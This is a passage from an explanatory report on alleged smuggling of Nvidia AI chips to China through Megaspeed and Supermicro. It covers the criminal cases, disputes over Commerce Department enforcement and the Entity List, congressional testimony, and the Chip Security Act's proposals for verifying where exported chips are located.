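American agents face the same limits on searches and subpoenas in Singapore as in Malaysia. They also cannot treat Megaspeed's purchases as illegal just because they were large. Until November 2026, exporters generally did not need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in a restricted country such as China.

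Who controls Megaspeed therefore matters. If a company in China secretly owned it, the original exports may have needed licences, and prosecutors would not have to show that any servers were later moved to China. Ownership by a Chinese citizen living in Singapore would not have the same effect, because the rule depended on where the company was headquartered.

If the purchases were lawful, prosecutors have to prove that particular servers went from Megaspeed or its suppliers to China without a licence, and that the accused knew this was illegal. Showing that a server is missing isn't enough, because the company could have sold it to someone in Malaysia.

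Much of the evidence that worked against earlier defendants would be weak in the Megaspeed case. In Houston, money from China suggested that Hsu had lied about having an American customer. But a cloud company could serve Chinese customers openly, because renting them computing power from a data centre in Southeast Asia was generally legal until November. Payments from Shenzhen, Chinese engineers and contracts with Chinese AI companies would all be consistent with a lawful business. Prosecutors would need shipping records, serial numbers found in China, or a witness who packed the servers.

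The December indictment avoids part of this problem by focusing on Megaspeed's alleged suppliers. Supermicro and its co-founder, Liaw, are American, so prosecutors could obtain their records and messages through ordinary American legal procedures. Prosecutors cite an April 2025 message in which Liaw allegedly thanked Shao "for bringing big business!" The Japanese order allegedly followed, and some of its servers contained Blackwell chips, according to Farrell.

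In the U.S. Department of Justice announcement, Attorney General Todd Blanche said Shao had coordinated shipments to China and used his own companies to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum sentence of 30 years. Conspiracy charges suit this kind of case because the crime is the agreement, so prosecutors don't have to trace every server to China. A jury will still want to hear where at least some of the servers went.

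Sun, the broker who pleaded guilty, may be able to tell them. But Shao is a fugitive, and a trial of Liaw in March would mainly be about what Liaw knew. The trial might produce a good deal of evidence about Megaspeed without a verdict on the company.

Blanche said the investigation behind this indictment had been running for more than a year, "in coordination with the Department of Commerce and the FBI". His statement is consistent with Justice having taken over the Megaspeed inquiry in late 2025. It also means Commerce still had a part in the Supermicro case, regardless of what happened to its own work on Megaspeed.

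### Singapore's complaint

American investigators need cooperation like the June 2025 visit because Singaporean officers have powers in Singapore that BIS agents lack. Cooperation in the other direction seems to have worked less well. The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that Singapore had asked for American help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance". The quotation is in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, a timeline that separates allegations from official records.

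Singapore is not bound to enforce another country's export controls, but it can prosecute fraud under its own laws, for example if someone lies to a supplier about who will use a server. To prove the lie, prosecutors would need to know what the buyer told the supplier. When the supplier is American, the order forms, emails and end-user statements may all be in the United States.

The request arrived a month after Teter's email and shortly before Commerce's reported pause, so it may have been unclear which department should answer it. Restrictions on sharing evidence are another possible reason, since American prosecutors usually need a judge's permission to share grand jury evidence with a foreign government, and intelligence agencies may refuse to release classified material. The complaint gives only one side's account, and the Justice Department does not comment on continuing investigations.

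If the complaint is fair and Singaporean officials received little American help, they are less likely to respond quickly to the next American request. That would hurt US prosecutors, who would look in Singapore for Megaspeed's bank records and employees and would need its courts to extradite anyone they charged there.

According to Oreskovic, Jensen Huang told senators he had learned that Singaporean authorities had detained Alice Huang. Her detention does not prove that she committed a crime in either country.

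### Why the FBI is involved

US officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies it, Jensen Huang has said he did not believe she was an operative, and Reuters could not reach her for comment. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, has admitted having an affair with her. The relationship matters to the investigation because a foreign agent close to the head of Nvidia might learn about the company's supplies and plans, or try to influence how it treated a customer. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

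The FBI's counterintelligence staff, rather than BIS, handle suspected espionage. According to Oreskovic, the New York Times cited US intelligence sources in reporting on 8 December that several Megaspeed executives had been in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. If so, the FBI would want to know whether the agency was directing the purchases or only collecting information.

Roman Rozhavsky, of the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, and the head of the bureau's New York office joined prosecutors in announcing the December indictment in the smuggling case, according to the Manhattan version of the U.S. Department of Justice release. The FBI's role in the related matter is less clear. President Trump said on 9 November that the FBI was "looking into" a matter involving Nvidia's chief executive, but neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had confirmed an investigation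 by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker.

Intelligence can make a criminal case harder to prosecute, because prosecutors want evidence they can show a jury, while intelligence officers may want to protect a source or keep watching a suspect. A federal law on classified evidence lets a judge approve a summary in place of a secret document. If the government still refuses to disclose something the defence needs, the judge can dismiss charges.

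Prosecutors can avoid much of this by leaving the spying out, since they don't need it for an export conviction. If they have the messages, invoices and shipping records, they can try the case on those alone. The alleged military links of Megaspeed's customers might still affect a sentence.

### The dispute over the Entity List

Commerce could have proposed restricting Megaspeed through the Entity List without waiting for a criminal case, because a listing requires only specific facts and reasonable cause. Megaspeed was still not on the list on 10 November 2026, about 17 months after the site visit, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

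Treasury had reportedly pushed for a listing. According to Public Trust Tracker's timeline, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was asked about it on 13 November and said, "Commerce has the pen." Three days later, according to the same timeline, Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Trump was defending Lutnick at the time, and it is unclear from this remark what Lutnick might have delayed or why. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has also challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed.

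Bessent's remark is only partly right. Commerce chairs the committee that decides on listings and publishes the result. But other departments on the committee can propose a company, and a majority vote is enough to add it. Commerce can therefore delay a listing fairly easily, but it should not be able to block one alone if the other departments insist.

Prosecutors sometimes ask regulators to delay a listing because it would alert the suspect, whose staff might then destroy records or move the chips. But Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025, when BIS agents interviewed Alice Huang at the company. After that, secrecy was a weak reason to keep the company off the list, although prosecutors might still have wanted to hide what evidence they had.

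A listing might also have been unfair if the evidence was weak. It can ruin a company that depends on American chips, and the company has no right to a hearing beforehand. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and no court has found otherwise. BIS could have taken the milder step of privately telling a supplier that sales to Megaspeed needed a licence, which would have let officials review each order without publicly accusing the company.

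The November 2026 rule has made the question a little less urgent, because most exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore now need a licence anyway, but it did not affect servers Megaspeed already had.

### Congress and Jensen Huang's testimony

The Republican chairs of the House China, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees wrote to Jensen Huang on 4 November to ask for a closed briefing. Later that month, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

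In a letter of 19 November, Representatives Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, both Democrats, asked Lutnick whether his department had let Nvidia "interfere with enforcement activity". They requested answers and documents by 1 December. Commerce should have the emails and any written orders to the agents. But the minority party in the House cannot issue subpoenas, so Lutnick could ignore the request unless Republicans joined it.

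Huang resigned in November but was back as chief executive when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

He argued that Nvidia could do little about it because the leaks probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". The alleged Japanese order fits that description. Nvidia's customer was Supermicro, Supermicro's was the Japanese company, and the Japanese company was allegedly buying for Megaspeed. But Nvidia knew Megaspeed, which it counted as a partner and had put on its own blacklist.

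Huang also told senators that he had only just learned why Nvidia cut Megaspeed off and could not recall when he first heard about the block. Teter had told the House committees a day earlier that he informed Huang "right away" in October 2025. Both could be telling the truth if Teter mentioned the block without giving the reason. That would still be odd, since a chief executive would normally ask why his company had stopped selling to a customer of this size. Sharpe Research found that the two men's accounts of who ran export compliance were closer, with both eventually describing it as a shared job.

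Teter said the earliest concern about diversion he remembered hearing inside Nvidia "probably" involved Supermicro, and he tentatively dated it to 2025. He did not think it was about the Liaw case. If he heard it before May, someone at Nvidia was already worried when Huang made his public denial, but the testimony does not establish the month or whether anyone told Huang.

Huang told Congress he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. Five days after the Senate hearing, prosecutors accused Shao of diverting chips on the company's behalf. Huang may not have known what was in sealed court papers, and the allegations still have to be proved, so the accusation doesn't make his testimony false. The indictment does not accuse Huang or Nvidia of taking part.

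Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into Huang on 8 November. In early December the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, that its quarterly report would be late because it was examining possible export violations and reviewing its disclosures. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC, says this was the first such deadline Nvidia had missed since 2006. After the indictment, Nvidia said it was cooperating with law enforcement.

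## Cases that Commerce investigators took to the FBI

The Justice Department reportedly asked Commerce to step back from the Megaspeed case. In other chip cases, Commerce investigators went to the FBI themselves because they believed their superiors were blocking them, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called any allegation that he had interfered in cases "completely false".

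### What the sources allege

The network's report, published on 3 December 2026, relied on four unnamed people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm, including at least one former official, according to Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026). They said dozens of inquiries into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China had stalled in 2025, and they blamed Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS.

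One source counted "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies, and said they were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Jensen Huang and the company's general counsel, Tim Teter. Another said inquiries into some high-volume exporters "just went away, and nothing happened". One source said Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day. Nvidia did not respond to the network.

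These accusations are serious, but they mostly describe the cases' outcomes rather than anyone's actions. Neither Raw Story nor International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026) describes Lutnick telling anyone to close a particular case. The meetings prove little by themselves, since Nvidia had licence applications before BIS and held records that the agents needed.

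The most specific act is the order to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, which Bloomberg reported separately. It came in the weeks after Teter asked Kessler by phone whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. Agents in almost any chip case want serial numbers or sales records from Nvidia, so if the order covered every request to the company, it could have slowed dozens of cases without anyone closing one. If 55 cases each needed three requests, Kessler, a busy political appointee, would have had 165 to approve.

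Teter testified that he contacted BIS after learning that the Singaporean authorities had questioned Alice Huang, because he wanted to know what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information, according to *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026). A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorised Nvidia beforehand to contact the investigators, but Teter reportedly told the agents by email that he had Kessler's permission.

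### Supermicro and the move to the FBI

A former law enforcement official told the network that the Supermicro case began at Commerce and the FBI joined later. "You don't normally bring a partner in unless you are really stopped up," the official said. This could explain why the FBI took so much of the credit in March for a case about export licences.

The official's remark about partners is an exaggeration, though. Three agencies worked on the Houston case, and BIS shared the Tampa case with HSI and the Pentagon's investigators. The FBI had its own reasons to be interested in Supermicro, a large public company with alleged customers in China. Commerce also hadn't dropped the matter, since its officials planned to inspect the buyer's servers in December 2025. However, BIS can send staff to check some servers even if its criminal investigators are making no progress.

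A Commerce agent can take a case to the FBI without a formal transfer. The two agencies' investigators know one another from joint work, and the FBI can open its own case when it receives credible information about a federal crime. ECRA also generally requires officials to share information relevant to enforcement with the other agencies that enforce the law. Agents who passed on evidence therefore didn't necessarily break the rules, even if their superiors disliked it.

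### Interference, or an agency that had stopped working?

Problems at the export bureau could also have stalled the cases. In the summer of 2025, sources told Reuters that the bureau was nearly paralysed. It had failed to issue expected rules, pushed out experts and lost staff through buyouts and resignations, according to Marine Link. In September, officials said that export controls had become a lower priority than trade negotiations and that tens of thousands of licence applications were unresolved, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

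Nvidia was one of the companies waiting for licences. In July 2025 it said the government had assured it of licences for the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed that sales would be allowed. Weeks later, BIS had issued none. If BIS couldn't promptly approve sales that Lutnick supported, it may well have been slow with investigations too. The delay also makes it harder to argue that Nvidia always got what it wanted from BIS.

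Paralysis is only a partial explanation. The Reuters sources also complained that BIS had stifled communication with industry, which is hard to reconcile with reports that Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day. If officials neglected smuggling cases to protect trade talks with China, they made a political choice, even if nobody interfered in any particular case.

CBS News had published similar complaints in November, in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). Former officials described Lutnick's tenure as one of "chaos" and "micromanaging", and alleged failures to act on evidence of smuggling. Micromanaging could cause such failures even if no one wished to help Nvidia, because decisions pile up when a secretary and his deputies insist on approving small ones.

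Commerce continued to investigate some chip cases. BIS agents carried out the undercover operation in the Houston case in May 2025, when Lutnick was already in charge of the department. David Peters, the department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee in February 2026 that the government was stepping up its efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Law.

So there was no general ban on chip cases. But officials may have let agents pursue small front companies and not Nvidia's bigger customers. One of the sources specifically mentioned high-volume exporters, and Nvidia had much less to lose from the prosecution of a small operator, like the man with a vacant office suite near Houston, than from the prosecution of a large customer.

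### Congress and Lutnick's testimony

Lawmakers were already asking for oversight of Commerce in mid-November, as Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*. The new allegations added to the pressure. Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, said the House Judiciary Committee should start examining in January "whether high crimes were committed within the Commerce Department", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge* (2026). Unspinly's comparison of news coverage, *Lutnick impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, reports that another Democrat, Ro Khanna, has called for Lutnick's impeachment.

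Republicans have been critical too. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 6 December that something had gone "badly wrong" inside Commerce and that Congress needed to find out who was responsible. A White House official said the next day that President Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

Lutnick had been due to appear at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December but backed out, and a Republican senator suggested a subpoena (Bragg, 2026, *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony*). On 2 December the committee announced that he would give a sworn interview on 17 December. CNBC reported that it would be held behind closed doors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December*).

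A day later, the hearing was apparently public again. In *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, Lotz and Pantazi (2026) reported that Lutnick had committed to testifying publicly on the 17th. The committee voted, with no audible opposition, to let its chairman subpoena him if he fails to appear. As of 8 December, the date had not changed.

Sworn testimony from Lutnick would carry more weight than his spokesman's denial, because lying to Congress under oath is a crime. Senators could ask whether he ever told anyone to pause or drop a chip case, and whether he discussed any open case with Nvidia. House Democrats have already asked him whether Nvidia received nonpublic information about evidence, targets or planned enforcement in the Megaspeed case. Senators may also ask about a highly classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang that, according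 to Lotz and Pantazi, reached Lutnick.

### Promoting exports and policing them

Even if Lutnick's denial is completely true, his department's structure would still be a problem. Commerce helps American companies sell abroad, and BIS both grants their export licences and investigates them when something goes wrong. Peters, who leads the BIS agents, answers to Kessler, who also oversees licensing. Kessler answers to Lutnick, whose best-known work has been on tariffs and trade deals.

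The Commerce Department both promotes exports and enforces export controls. These jobs conflict when the suspect is a large buyer of American chips, because a successful investigation means American companies lose a customer. Having one department do both also has benefits, since a regulator needs to talk to the industry it regulates, and enforcement protects honest exporters from competitors who cheat.

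The conflict has grown as chip sales have become a matter of presidential policy. BIS has taken on tasks central to Trump's economic agenda, including vetting Nvidia's bids to sell processors to China and the Middle East, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). The government also plans to take a share of H200 revenue, which would give it a direct financial interest in sales to China.

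The industry can influence the rules as well as the cases. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said Teter had testified to having direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before they came out, and to sharing drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. Officials often show drafts to companies because the companies know the products best, but it is much harder to justify giving potential targets of a restriction an early look. Nvidia says it routinely contacts BIS and other agencies to provide information and seek guidance.

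Megaspeed is the clearest example of delay. Commerce added it to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the site visit in Singapore and after weeks of public scandal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, State and Defense had urged Commerce for months to list the company. Those three would be a majority of the five departments that can sit on the committee, so it is unclear why they didn't force a vote. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that it would be unusual for Commerce to disregard other agencies' advice on such a matter.

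Officials can also have personal conflicts of interest. House Democrats are examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, shaped his decisions on chip exports. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, reviewed the financial disclosures of about 110 senior Commerce appointees and counted 30 with conflicts it considered significant, though it acknowledged that a pro-business bias at Commerce was not new. The count doesn't show that anyone's finances affected a smuggling case.

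### The case for moving criminal enforcement

Some lawmakers have raised the possibility of stripping Lutnick of his authority over export controls, according to Mollman. That could mean anything from changing the chain of command to moving the whole export control bureau out of Commerce. A narrower change would leave licensing and civil penalties at Commerce and give criminal investigations to the FBI, with the Justice Department in charge.

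The main advantage is that the people deciding whether to pursue a smuggler would not also be responsible for selling chips. An attorney general can have political reasons to drop a case, but nobody judges the Justice Department by how many servers American companies export. The FBI also has far more agents than BIS and has surveillance powers that BIS lacks.

The United States already does something like this with weapons. The State Department licenses arms exports and can fine companies that break the rules, but it leaves most criminal investigations to HSI and the FBI. Arms exporters still get licences and prosecutors still bring cases, so separating the licensing office from the criminal investigators is at least possible.

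After a transfer, agents would also no longer have to go around their superiors. If the allegations are right, whether a case continued in 2025 may have depended on whether its agent knew someone at the FBI and was willing to displease a superior.

### The case for leaving it at BIS

BIS agents work alongside the people who write the export rules and process licence applications. If a company applies for a licence to ship servers to Malaysia, withdraws the application and then sends similar servers to Thailand, someone at BIS might notice, whereas an FBI agent would first have to know that the application existed.

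BIS can also act when there isn't enough evidence for a criminal case. It can fine a company or use a temporary denial order to stop it from trading in controlled goods. Criminal investigators could still ask BIS for such an order after a transfer, but BIS would no longer have its own agents on the case. The best time for an order is often just before a shipment leaves, so a delay of a few days could make the order useless.

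The Office of Export Enforcement handles many controlled goods besides chips. If Congress moved only the chip investigators, different offices would investigate the same smuggler's GPUs and aircraft parts. If it moved all the investigators, some experienced agents would probably leave during the reorganisation. BIS has already had nearly 20 percent staff turnover, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

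A transfer would not fix weak rules. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Kessler about a gap in the controls on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) explains that Huawei had used a shell company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries to presume that any advanced chip they export needs a licence, unless they complete certain checks.

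That presumption relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren argued that the foundry rule lost much of its force when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The FBI can't fix this sort of gap through investigation, because a prosecutor can't charge someone for exporting without a licence if none was required.

### Whether the FBI could replace Commerce

The FBI would still depend on BIS for the licence determination and for proof that nobody had a licence. A commerce secretary who wanted to protect a company could delay both. A delay would look suspicious in a case involving H100s, since anyone can calculate from the published specifications that the chip is far above the threshold. It would be easier to defend if the need for a licence depended on who owned the buyer or which version of the rules applied at the time. Congress could reduce the risk by setting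 a deadline for determinations in criminal cases.

BIS agents investigate only illegal exports. The FBI has many other duties, including investigating terrorism, cybercrime and espionage, and its leaders can reassign agents when something urgent comes up.

The FBI is also subject to politics, so it doesn't matter much which department has the agents if a president wants chip cases dropped. The FBI director and the attorney general are presidential appointees, like Lutnick and Kessler. Trump himself made the H200 decision, hours after his Justice Department had announced a crackdown on smuggling the same chip. Lawmakers complained about this in a letter to Lutnick that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published.

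Overlapping powers let one agency pursue a case that the other's leaders block. For example, if the leaders of each agency would block one case in five, and they decide independently, both would block only one case in 25. If only one agency could investigate, its leaders would block one in five.

Having two agencies is less of an advantage than it seems, because both answer to the same president and the FBI needs BIS's paperwork. But if the Supermicro case did stall at Commerce, it went forward because there was a second agency to take it to. This is a good argument for keeping investigators at both agencies, and for telling the Justice Department about every serious chip case when it opens, so that an agent doesn't have to go there in secret.

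A full transfer is unlikely soon. ECRA gives its enforcement powers to the commerce secretary, so Congress would have to amend the law, and Trump could veto the change. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but they are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

They will have more influence over funding. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds Commerce, has said he is prepared to withhold money from the department. Unless he exempts the Office of Export Enforcement, doing so could hurt the agents who complained.

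### Records that could settle the dispute

Four anonymous sources and a denial from a spokesman aren't enough to establish what happened. The government should have records that are:

| Record | Would support the allegations | Would weaken them |
|---|---|---|
| BIS case logs, 2024 to 2026 | Nvidia cases stopped while similar cases continued | All kinds of cases slowed down together |
| Calendars and phone records | Work stopped soon after meetings with Nvidia | Work stopped before the meetings, or shows no pattern |
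| Requests sent through Kessler | Long delays or unexplained refusals | Quick approvals |
| Closing memos | Agents objected, or nobody recorded a reason | Career supervisors cited weak evidence |
| FBI opening documents | Agents reported that superiors were blocking them | The FBI joined as an ordinary partner |

The case logs would be especially useful for comparing the Nvidia cases with agents' other cases. If agents issued new subpoenas or interviewed witnesses in half of their other cases during 2025, but in only five of 55 Nvidia cases, a staff shortage would be a poor explanation. If both groups slowed by the same amount, the department's general disorder would be a better explanation. The number of closed cases alone means little, because investigators close many cases for good reasons.

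Records at the Export Enforcement Coordination Center could show when Commerce and the FBI each became interested in Supermicro. The center is part of Homeland Security, so Commerce's leaders would have had difficulty changing its records.

Congress has an unusually direct way to get some of this information. Under ECRA, Commerce must give the relevant committees "any information obtained at any time" under the export regulations if the chair or the senior minority member asks for it. Warren used this provision in July to ask about foundries. It should cover licence applications and company records, but Commerce could argue that internal emails and calendars are not information it "obtained". A committee would probably need to subpoena those, and Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

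The Justice Department will probably refuse to hand over files from open investigations, and grand jury material is secret. The Supermicro case may be the easiest to check, because it has already led to charges. Liaw's trial is due in March 2027, and his lawyers have good reason to ask how the investigation began and why another agency took it over.

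## The Chip Security Act and location checks

Once an AI chip has left the United States, officials can locate it only by checking in person or trusting someone's records. The Chip Security Act would order the Commerce Department to require a more reliable way to locate exported chips. In December 2026, congressional negotiators added it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

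### What the bill would require

A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have required companies such as Nvidia to equip their AI chips with location-verification technology before exporting them, and would have given Commerce 180 days to put the requirement in place.

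Under the original bill, anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export the chips would also have to tell BIS promptly after getting credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. At present, a company that learns of a diversion may not knowingly go on dealing in those goods, but it generally doesn't have to report what it has learned. Much would depend on the meaning of "credible". A supplier whose customer refuses to open some boxes, as Megaspeed reportedly did, might decide that its information isn't definite enough to report.

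The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version of the act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the new text, which sets a one-year deadline for Commerce and calls for a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism can be software, or periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists statements by the companies as another option. Commerce would choose among these after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments.

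This is much looser than the older wording quoted by Avellar and Grunewald, which specifically called for location verification. Under the committee's version, Commerce could rely on scheduled visits, even though Supermicro's customer allegedly prepared dummy servers for such visits. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, rightly points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. The choice would also fall to a department whose leaders are accused of stalling smuggling cases.

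The committee's text covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Hsu's purchases in the Houston case were domestic sales on paper, and a smuggler who hides an export won't arrange an audit for it. The bill would help with such chips only if manufacturers put the same technology into every chip, including those they sell at home, which may well be cheaper for them than making two versions. The requirement also wouldn't apply to chips already abroad unless they moved to another country or changed hands.

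### Into the defence bill

By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export measures to the National Defense Authorization Act. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the sponsors the last approval they needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the measures, said any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The committee's version would not guarantee this, because an audit does not tag chips.

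On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defense bill text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) confirms that the bill includes the Chip Security Act, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. As of 8 December, neither chamber had voted on the text, but the House could vote within days.

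If the bill becomes law this month with the committee's one-year deadline, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement, though it could act sooner.

### How a chip's reply limits its distance

The location check with the most support among researchers measures the time a message takes to travel between the chip and a "landmark", a trusted server at a known place. The chip needs its own secret cryptographic key, which recent Nvidia chips have.

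1. The landmark sends the chip a signed message containing a new random number. The signature lets the chip confirm that the message came from the landmark.
2. The chip signs the random number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the chip's signature. A correct one identifies the chip, and the new random number means that nobody can reuse a recording of an earlier reply.
4. The landmark measures how long the exchange took and works out the greatest distance the message could have covered.

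If *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the time for the round trip, the distance *d* cannot be more than:

*d* ≤ (*v* × *t*) / 2

The formula divides by two because the message travels out and back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip it can cover 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds is not in Shenzhen, but it could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, which are both within 1,000 km of Singapore. This may be enough for a US official worried about China. An official checking a licence for one building would want more landmarks. The reply time to each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip has to be in the area where all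 the circles overlap.

Light travels faster in empty space, at about 300 km per millisecond, and nothing can exceed that speed. A prosecutor who wanted a limit that no defence expert could dispute would use this figure. The 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km, which would still rule out Shenzhen.

Officials learn much less from a slow reply. Indirect cable routes, busy networks and the time the chip needs to sign its answer all add delay, so a chip in Singapore might sometimes take 30 milliseconds to reply. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, because one fast reply is enough to limit how far away the chip can be. If every reply is slow, the chip may be in China or may just have a poor connection.

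The research centre CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. With an error of that size, the method might not distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the water in Malaysia, though it could easily distinguish either from China.

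Researchers have built a prototype on the H100. Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary but give no test results. There seem to be no public figures on how often such a system misidentifies the country a chip is in, and Commerce should have some before it orders companies to use one.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that data-centre operators could use to monitor their chips. It also confirmed that it was developing a way to verify a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, which it planned to introduce on Blackwell chips.

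On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced a wider compliance programme. It will make the company's free monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Fleet Intelligence appears to have grown out of the optional 2025 software. It combines delay measurements with server data to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

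That deployment is much bigger than a laboratory prototype, but Megaspeed alone may have bought a similar number of GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies there must join the monitoring programme to become official partners, so Nvidia has some leverage over companies that want its chips. Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement.

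Under its own programme, Nvidia decides which customers have to take part and can change that decision, and it has a commercial reason not to upset large buyers. A front company posing as an American server business would not count as a foreign neocloud. With a legal requirement like the bill's, Nvidia could not exempt a favoured customer, and a duty to report would get warning signs in its data to BIS.

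### Other ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways to check a chip's location that they think the government or companies could introduce within about a year.

| Method | How it works | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Trace a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low |
| Fixed cameras | Watch the servers by secure live video | Medium |
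| Directed video tour | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them to | Medium |
| On-site inspection | Visit the site and check the chips | High |
| Random return request | Ask the owner to send in a particular chip | High |
| Delay check | Time the chip's signed replies | High |

The most unusual method is the random return request. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. A chip that arrived on time was probably already in the country. Officials could then also examine the hardware itself, which software checks don't allow.

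Data centres already remove GPUs from working servers to replace faulty ones. A study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could lend owners a spare chip while theirs is out of the server. They propose starting in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, because the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

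Their rating of "high" for the delay check seems generous for a method without published error rates. The check also works only when a chip is installed, switched on and connected. It could not have located the boards in the New Jersey warehouse or any server in a crate on its way to Hong Kong.

But a landmark can test thousands of chips a day without anyone traveling to inspect them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend using landmarks for the first check, followed by a video tour or a visit when something looks wrong.

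### What investigators would gain

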